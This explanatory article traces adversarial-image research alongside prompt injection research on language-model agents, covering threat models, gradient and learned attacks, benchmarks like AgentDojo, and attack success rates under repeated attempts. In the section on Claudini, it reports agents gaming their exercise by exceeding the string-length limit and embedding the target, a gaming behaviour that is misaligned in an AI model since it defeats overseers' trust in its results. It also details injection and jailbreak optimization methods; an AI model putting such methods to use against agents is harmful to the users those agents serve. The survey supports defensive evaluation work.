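# Prompt injection defenses and the earlier history of broken adversarial-example defenses

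## Adversarial images, prompt injection and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, to which somebody has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads as data, and the model then acts for the attacker instead of the user. Research on adversarial images in their present form dates from about 2013, and research on prompt injection from 2022. Both fields have produced many defenses, and in both, other researchers soon broke most of the defenses they re-tested. Many of those defenses had looked strong on publication, largely because of how their developers measured robustness.

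### Images: a bounded change that maximizes the error

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a label such as "cat" or "school bus". Developers train it by adjusting its weights (internal numbers) to reduce a loss $L$, a score that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label $y$. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that tiny, computed changes made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs as ostriches.

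The direction of a change to an image matters more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Most later work gives the attacker a fixed budget and states the problem like this:

$$\max_{d\,:\;|d_i|\,\le\, e\ \text{for every } i}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)$$

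Here $d$ is the perturbation, a list with one change for each pixel value, and $e$ is the largest change allowed to any single value. The altered image $x+d$ must also remain a valid image. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with $e$ = 8/255, a common choice, the attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Papers call this limit an $\ell_\infty$ bound, after the mathematical name for the largest single change in a list. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest total change that yields a chosen wrong label. A fixed budget makes scoring simpler, because the evaluator can set $e$, attack every test image, and count how many the classifier still gets right.

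Exhaustive search cannot solve this maximization. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. Practical attacks therefore increase the loss step by step, and a harmful $d$ may still exist when an attack fails to find one.

The bound has critics. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that it is narrow and a poor match for real threats. They keep it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

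### Language models: instructions in the wrong place

A language model takes text and continues it. An agent is a program that runs a language model and gives it tools, which are functions that read an inbox, edit a calendar or send a payment when the model's output calls for them.

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to summarize the morning's email and enter any appointments in her calendar. The program that runs the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the secretary's request into one text. The model first calls the inbox tool, and the program runs the call and appends three emails to the same text. Two are ordinary. The third is a brochure from a caterer, who has added a sentence at the end telling any software that processes the message to rename Friday's staff meeting "Pancake Day".

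The model now continues the longer text. If it treats the sentence as part of the brochure, the secretary gets her summary, perhaps with a remark about an odd line at the end. If it treats the sentence as an instruction, it outputs a call to the calendar tool, and the program executes that call with the secretary's permissions and renames Friday's meeting. She has done nothing careless and may never open the brochure. If the model had a payment tool instead of the calendar, the same steps would move money.

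Prompt injection is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups it with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of a database query before adding the user's input. This works because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from values. English has no such grammar, and developers train language models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

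Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids. In the caterer's case, the user is the victim.

### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues consider it part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

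Some attack goals are harder to achieve than others. An attacker may want a classifier to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Attackers usually want an agent to take a specific action, such as transferring money or leaking a file, though some only want to derail the user's task.

For images, the budget $e$ limits what the attacker may change. For agents, the usual assumption, which Narisetty and colleagues spell out, is that the attacker controls the content of at least one outside source, such as an email or a web page, but not the model's weights or the program that enforces permissions. This assumption has no equivalent of $e$, which matters a good deal for how far the lessons from images carry over to agents.

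Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the input. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's numerical score for each possible output from those who see only the finished text or label.

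The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defense. If its designers claim robustness to changes of up to 8/255, an attack that needs 16/255 shows something useful about the defense's limits but does not break it.

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning by having the evaluator assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even if the attacker has only black-box access. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from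 the observed one.

Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computing budgets and give their attacker a large one, because they want to know whether a defense works at all. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers far less protection than a cipher.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that existed before the defense, such as a list of known injection texts. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or optimizes against a particular defense, knowing how it works. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to static attacks as necessary but of very limited value as evidence, because these attacks were tuned on earlier systems and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to security.

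*RobustBench* (2020) is a public ranking of image classifiers under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of white-box and black-box attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all the images AutoAttack produces at a perturbation size of 8/255, and concludes that the setting is unrealistically strong. But AutoAttack optimizes only against the classifier, so the detection rate was measured on images that were not designed to evade a detector. An attacker who knew about the detector would optimize against it too.

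### Why a measured rate is a floor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Robust accuracy, the usual measure for classifiers, is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly without an attack, and an attack flips 38 of those 95, robust accuracy is 57% and the ASR is 40% (38 of 95). Some papers would report an ASR of 43% because they divide by all 100 images and count the 5 that were already mislabeled as successes, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which images it covers.

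Both figures depend on the attacks that the evaluator happened to run. Suppose two attacks, A and B, face the same ten images. A fools the classifier on images 1 to 3, and B on images 4 to 6. Each has an ASR of 30%, and a table that lists them side by side suggests a classifier that survives seven times in ten. An attacker who has both uses A where A works and B where B works, and wins on six images. Had B succeeded on images 1 to 3 as well, the combined figure would have stayed at 30%. The two averages cannot distinguish these situations, so the evaluator has to take the best attack for each input separately. Writing $c_a(x)=1$ when the classifier is still right on image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

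$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ c_a(x) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ c_a(x).$$

In the example, the first expression gives 40% and the second 70%. Even 40% may overstate the classifier's robustness, because a third attack that nobody ran might succeed on image 7. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a measured ASR is a lower limit on what an attacker can do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the asymmetry behind this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: one working attack is enough to defeat a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

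Another reason the rate is a floor is that a language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. If an injection works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 25 emails has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.95^{25}$).

Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the effect on real agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025. They tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the average over 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some goals must have been much harder to reach than others.

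Adapting the attack raised the success rate even more. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of cases. NIST's team and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

### AgentDojo

NIST ran those tests on AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a travel agency, a chat workspace and a bank. In each environment, an agent works with tools while an attacker plants text in what it reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, each of which is a goal for the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

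| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each user task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it, so the framework can place the planted text where the agent will look. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

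AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. ASR should be read alongside the other two metrics, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Cohere's Command R+ had a targeted ASR below 1%, but it solved only 25% of user tasks without an attack. Weak models often fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons they fail at the user's.

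The attacks that come with AgentDojo are fixed templates with a slot for the attacker's goal, and their success depends heavily on wording. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, three of the templates each succeeded in under 6% of cases, while a fourth, which poses as a message from the user, succeeded in roughly half. A defense tested only against the first three would have had few successful attacks to stop. Debenedetti and colleagues describe AgentDojo as an extensible framework and invite others to add adaptive attacks, but an evaluation that uses only the supplied templates is still static. They also propose counting a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds, which applies the per-input worst case to agents.

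Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. NIST's staff repaired faulty cases and added goals such as running a malicious program and copying out a user's files. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

### The two histories in dates

For images:

- **2013:** Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples and name them.
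- **2017:** *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defense as two sides of one bounded optimization problem.
- **2018:** Athalye and colleagues get past most of the defenses they re-test from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
- **2019:** Carlini and colleagues publish their guide to evaluation.
- **2020:** *RobustBench* gives the field a common ranking.

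For language models:

- **2022:** The programmer Simon Willison gives prompt injection its name.
- **2023:** *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrates injection through retrieved content on real systems, among them Microsoft's Bing Chat.
- **2024:** AgentDojo appears.
- **2025:** Nasr and colleagues re-test twelve defenses with adaptive attacks and exceed 90% success against most of them.
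- **2026:** NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models, with at least one successful attack on every model.

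## How attacks are found: gradient methods, learned attackers and people

A measured attack success rate is a lower limit on what a better attack could achieve, so its value as evidence depends on how well the evaluator searched for attacks. On images, a short program that follows the gradient finds attacks so well that people rarely beat it, but the same approach works poorly on text. The strongest tests of prompt injection defenses therefore use attacks written by language models and by people.

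### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on an image classifier within a fixed budget $e$. It starts from a random point in the permitted range around the image and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+a\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size $a$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $e$ from the original. For example, if $a$ is 3, $e$ is 8 and the gradient stays positive, a pixel value of 100 goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign.

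PGD ignores the size of the gradient because the budget limits each value separately. For a small change $d$, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. If no $d_i$ may exceed $a$ in size, this sum is largest when $d_i = a\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$ for every $i$, where it equals $a\sum_i |g_i|$. Since even a small picture has thousands of values, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the loss.

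*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made PGD the usual choice of attack from 2017 on. In one of its experiments, the attack started from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together. This suggested that further gradient search would find little improvement. That inference fails when a classifier's gradients are useless, because the attack then does equally poorly from every starting point.

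### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. If the correct label's score leads the next highest by 20, its probability is about 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. The loss is then zero, and its gradient gives the attack almost no guidance. Training that inflates the scores can cause this without making the classifier harder to fool.

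Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner avoided the problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) by working on the scores directly. Their attack minimizes

$$\|d\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+d)-Z_t(x+d),\;-k\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the score for label $i$, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\|d\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared changes. While another label still leads $t$, the second term is positive, and its gradient stays useful however large the lead is. The constant $k$ sets the margin by which $t$ has to win. The attack tries several values of $c$ to find the smallest change that still produces $t$, whereas PGD spends a fixed budget. Evaluators often combine the two by running PGD on a loss made from the scores. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method whose developers had reported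 a success rate of 0.5%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD requires the evaluator to choose a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss. Poor choices make a defense look better, and the person choosing is often the one who built the defense. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed the choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020). Their bundle, AutoAttack, contains four attacks:

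- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method on a difference of scores, divided by the spread among the top scores, so that inflating all the scores changes nothing;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help.

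An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Anyone can run the bundle without knowing how a defense works. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

The *RobustBench* ranking relies on AutoAttack only for classifiers that generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and don't run an optimization of their own while classifying. Defenses that lack these properties can disrupt an automatic attack even though images that fool the model still exist, so a good AutoAttack score would mean little for them. They need an adaptive attack, designed for the specific defense. After designing such attacks for thirteen defenses, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial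 Example Defenses* (2020) that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Six years later, AI agents have tested that claim.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker cannot change a token by 3%. The main attempt to use gradients anyway is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to jailbreak models. In prompt injection, the attacker appends a string $s$ of perhaps 20 tokens to the planted instruction and picks a target output, such as the opening of a harmful tool call. The search lowers the loss

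$$L(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i\mid \text{context},\,s,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_T$ are the tokens of the target. If a three-token target has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the model produces it 36% of the time, and the loss is 1.02. Each step of GCG goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the choice of token at each of the 20 positions. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how swapping it in would change the loss.
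2. Make a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw 512 single swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each resulting string.
4. Keep the string with the lowest loss.

The standard setting is 500 steps, so optimizing one short string takes 256,000 runs of the model.

Most of that computation is needed because a gradient reliably predicts the effect of only very small changes. A PGD step is small enough for the prediction to hold, but swapping a token replaces one point in the model's internal space with another that may be far away, where the prediction can be badly wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to narrow the choice of swaps. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, and GCG tests 512 of them on the model. It also changes one position at a time, so it can miss a pair of swaps that help only together.

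Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that write ordinary text. They used gradients against only one of the twelve defenses they tested, a prompt designed to stop jailbreaks. Against that defense, the gradient method GCG had a 96% success rate and a learned attacker had 98%.

### Eight defenses, each with its own attack

GCG can still be strong when the attacker has the model's weights. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, matched an attack from the GCG family to each of eight defenses:

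| Defense | What the matched attack does |
|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt; delimiters around tool output; repeating the user's request; training on failed attacks | Runs plain GCG against the defended agent |
| Trained detector; language model asked whether the text is an attack | Adds a second loss that rewards a "safe" verdict |
| Filter that rejects improbable text | Builds the string from left to right out of plausible tokens, with a method called AutoDAN |
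| Paraphrasing the tool output | Optimizes one string to steer the agent and another to make the paraphraser reproduce the first |

For the detectors, the attack minimizes a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{joint}}=\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

If the agent and the detector tokenize text differently, the search cannot compute one gradient for both, so it alternates between their losses at each step.

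Zhan and colleagues drew 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases. Half aimed at direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and half at stealing data. One agent used Vicuna-7B, a small open model that they prompted to use tools, and the other used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained to call tools. They tested all eight defenses on the Vicuna agent and six on the Llama agent, whose fixed conversation format already separates tool output from the rest. The attack matched to each defense succeeded in more than 50% of cases for every defense on both agents.

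With no defense, the benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The rise from 9% to over 50% comes partly from optimizing the attack string and partly from adapting it to the defense, because an optimized string is stronger than a fixed one even without that adaptation.

Zhan and colleagues tested the defenses under conditions that favoured the attacker. They had white-box access to the agent and the defense, and they optimized a separate string for each case, with the user's exact request in the context. An attacker who plants text in a product review does not know what the reader will ask the agent to do. The result is good evidence that the eight defenses are not robust, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be to break one in a real attack.

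They also tracked how often the output began with the target text, because forcing those words is only a proxy for the harmful action. Against the model trained on failed attacks, GCG often produced the target text, but the agent did not carry out the action. AutoDAN had the lowest rate of exact matches but a high ASR, because many outputs expressed nearly the same thing in other words.

### Propose, score, select, update

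Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They describe every attack they used as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method that proposes the next batch. This description fits GCG, which uses gradients to propose candidates, and also a person who tries a sentence, sees it fail and rewrites it.

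For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and used the original paper's benchmark where they could. The success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tasks and attackers differ between defenses.

#### An attacker that learns

The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model whose weights change during the attack. For each test case, it writes a candidate text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and then writes another, for five rounds. The best of the five scores counts. After 32 such sessions per test case, the training algorithm GRPO adjusts the weights to make texts that scored better than their group more likely. Nasr and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training and gave it the methodology section of the paper describing the defense.

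Against Data Sentinel, a detector that relies on a hidden key, the attacker's first simple attempts all scored badly. Midway through training, it produced a few texts that partly worked, and it soon refined them into one that exploited details of the mechanism. With a small budget, the attack would have ended while scores were still low, and the detector would have looked sound. Scores against the other defenses rose more gradually.

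People still had to write a scoring function for each defense, and a careless one misleads the attacker. In the test of StruQ, a model trained to ignore commands inside data, the score measured how probable a chosen word was in the model's output. The attacker learned to raise the score by repeating the word many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition, but this showed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand for such tricks.

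#### An evolutionary search

The second automated attack searches for texts without changing the weights. It keeps a pool of candidates and shows a sample of them, with their scores and the agent's responses, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new ones. The search then plants each new text in the simulated environment and runs the agent.

Nasr and colleagues had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure would not guide the search while every attempt was failing. The program sorted texts into cells by length and diversity and kept only the best one in each cell, so that a single successful style could not crowd out the rest. Each case was limited to 800 queries, though progress usually stopped after 100 to 200.

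They ran this search on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, leaving out the banking environment, which they considered less realistic. Tests without any defense show how much the search adds to AgentDojo's strongest fixed template:

| Model, no defense | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
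| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The medians cover only the cases where the search succeeded. GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly robust on the fixed template. Nasr and colleagues saw no new kind of trick among the successful texts, which used known disguises such as false system logs, other languages and encodings. The search was strong because it adapted a known trick to each case.

### People against the search

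For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a user task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo, and entrants wrote the text that the agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they saw only pseudonyms for the models and weren't told which challenges had a defense. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200, so people kept improving attacks that already worked. Entrants solved all 40 challenges.

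The contest and the evolutionary search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defense. Entrants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best entrant who tried every scenario succeeded in 75%. The comparison is uneven in several ways, so it doesn't establish that people are much better attackers than programs.

The collective figure counts a scenario as won if any entrant won it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, so the group could be almost certain to win even if each person had only a small chance. The search ran once per scenario, without a restart. Its results vary a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have raised its score.

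The individual figure comes from only the three entrants who tried all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them. The best person won about 22 scenarios (75%) and the search won 20 (69%). People also put different amounts of effort into different challenges, while the search had the same budget for each.

Comparing query counts is also inconclusive. The entrants as a group needed fewer queries, and the best used as few as 50, but a person may think for minutes between submissions, while a program can run continuously. The human figure may also understate what experts can do, because the entrants worked without knowing the defenses.

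The success rate per submission is even harder to interpret. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard detector. The two versions probably attracted people of different skill, or entrants reused texts they had already polished, since a filter can hardly have made the agent easier to attack. The contest is excellent evidence of which scenarios people can break.

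### Repeated attempts

Attackers can keep trying, so some developers now publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

Anthropic confirms the design of the test in the model's system card, a safety report published with its release. It says the security firm Gray Swan took attacks from a public contest, kept those that worked on several models, and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The card charts prompt injection through outside data separately from a combined score that also includes jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user. The Decoder's figures may come from the combined score, so they may not measure injection through outside data alone.

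If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, ten tries would succeed with probability $1-0.953^{10}$, or about 38%, which is close to the reported 33.6%. A hundred tries would succeed about 99% of the time, far above the reported 63%. If instead each try worked 7.5% of the time in 63% of cases and never in the other 37%, the success rates after one, ten and a hundred tries would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would fit too, including one in which attacks on the hard cases succeed after several thousand tries.

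The gap always has the same direction. If $p_s$ is the chance per try in scenario $s$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{s}\big[1-(1-p_s)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

An evaluator who extrapolates from the one-try success rate will overestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds whenever some scenarios are harder than others. Reporting only the one-try rate underestimates that attacker's success, which is a more dangerous mistake.

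Newer system cards have the same pattern. The table sets the reported rates beside what independent tries would give:

| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's contest attacks | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 tries) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% (200) | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | nearly 100% |
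| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer contest attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer contest attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% (200) | 67% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's February 2026 report on that model's card and apply to the model operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attack attempts. The Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5. For that card, Anthropic replaced Gray Swan's older test with a newer one, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, because Claude models had been at or near the top score on the older test for several releases.

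That comparison between companies has two weaknesses. It is a static test with a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If this difference matters, it puts Claude at a disadvantage.

The coding result for Opus 5 depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and they were spread over 13 scenarios, almost a third of the total. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results to its Mythos 5 model, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. In its research on browser agents, Anthropic instead divides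 by the number of attacks that the model actually encountered, and reports a success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

Comparing cards from different years is also risky. Attacks succeeded in 10% of coding scenarios against Opus 4.5 in 2025 and in 32.5% against Opus 5 in 2026. A stronger attacker probably explains the rise, because Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against the same attacker, but neither card includes a side-by-side test of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. The Opus 5 card describes its coding attacker as adaptive, although that attacker was trained on earlier models and Gray Swan's tool then transferred its methods to Opus 5. By the definition used here, it was adaptive only to the earlier models. The computer-use attacker did optimize directly against the test cases.

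Anthropic argues that 200 attempts on a known scenario are more than a real attacker would get, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and repeated failures make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company but weaker for text on a public web page. Thousands of agents may read the page, each reading is another attempt, and the victims have no easy way to connect the attempts.

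### Agents that write attack algorithms

Evaluators would test defenses more often if they did not have to invent the attack themselves. The learned attackers of 2025 write attack texts automatically, but people built the search and decided how to score it. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent writes the search algorithm.

The agent starts with code for 33 published attacks from the GCG family, their results, and a script that evaluates a method under a fixed computing budget. It reads the results, writes a new optimizer, runs it on GPUs, and repeats this about 100 times. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the main run, the optimizers had to make three small open models output random sequences of ten tokens. Random sequences have no meaning that a method could exploit, so progress has to come from better optimization.

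The next test ran the best methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection that the agent had not used in its run. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 instructions the agent had not worked with, the new methods succeeded every time, while the best older method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded on 82%.

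*Claudini* found little that was new in the winning algorithms. The agents mostly merged two or three published methods and tuned the result, and their more original ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier attacks. With GCG as its only starting point, Opus 4.6 only got the loss down to 2.12 on one of the small models, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The large gain from recombination also means that researchers had been judging defenses with attacks that were far from their best settings.

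The runs needed human supervision. Once the agent stopped finding real improvements in a run against an OpenAI safety filter, it began to lengthen the attack string beyond the limit and try one random seed after another. Its training loss fell, but its results on unseen cases did not improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could put the target into the attack string, because the allowed string was longer than the target. This was a valid solution to the exercise but useless as an attack method, so people had to forbid it.

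The 2020 claim by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues was about the work that comes before optimization, when somebody studies a defense, finds the part that misleads standard attacks, and decides what to optimize instead. In *Claudini*, people had already made that decision. They gave the agent a target text and a number to reduce, and it produced general methods that happen to work on Meta-SecAlign.

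AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, comes closer to testing the claim. It asks agents to break 75 defenses against adversarial images without human help. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 21% of the real defenses and 75% of the simpler ones made in the style of security puzzles. The claim was therefore too strong as a general rule, but it was a fair description of most real defenses in 2025. The 21% is a lower limit, because it reflects only what that year's agents could do.

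*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at minimum withstand this kind of automated research. The discovered algorithms need gradients, so outside researchers can run this test on open models but not on commercial models that they can reach only through a public interface.

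## Near-zero attack rates that came from weak tests

A defense can bring the measured attack success rate close to zero without removing any of the inputs that fool the model, by disrupting the method the evaluator uses to find them. The rate then stays low until somebody searches in another way. Defenses for image classifiers usually disrupted the gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. Prompt injection defenses seldom did that, and many had low rates because the attacks used to test them were weak from the start.

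### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2016. It changes how a classifier turns its raw scores $Z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary classifiers use a temperature $T$ of 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so a handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 15% for "1" instead of almost 100% for "7". Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, then trained a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. They set the second network's temperature back to 1 for normal use. They expected the softer labels to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in the image.

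At a temperature of 1, a label that scores 5 higher than the only other label gets a probability of about 99%. At a temperature of 100, the network needs a lead of 500 for the same confidence, so training pushes its scores that far apart. When the temperature returns to 1, that lead leaves the other label with a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which the computer rounds to zero. As a side effect, the gradient of the loss also becomes zero.

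An attacker can undo this by dividing every score by 100. The largest score remains the largest, so every image keeps its label, and an image that fools the network with divided scores also fools the original. Carlini and Wagner got the same benefit by computing their loss on the scores instead of the probabilities. Their attack succeeded on every image, compared with the 0.5% that the developers had reported, so the developers' tests had missed adversarial images that already existed.

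### Obfuscated gradients

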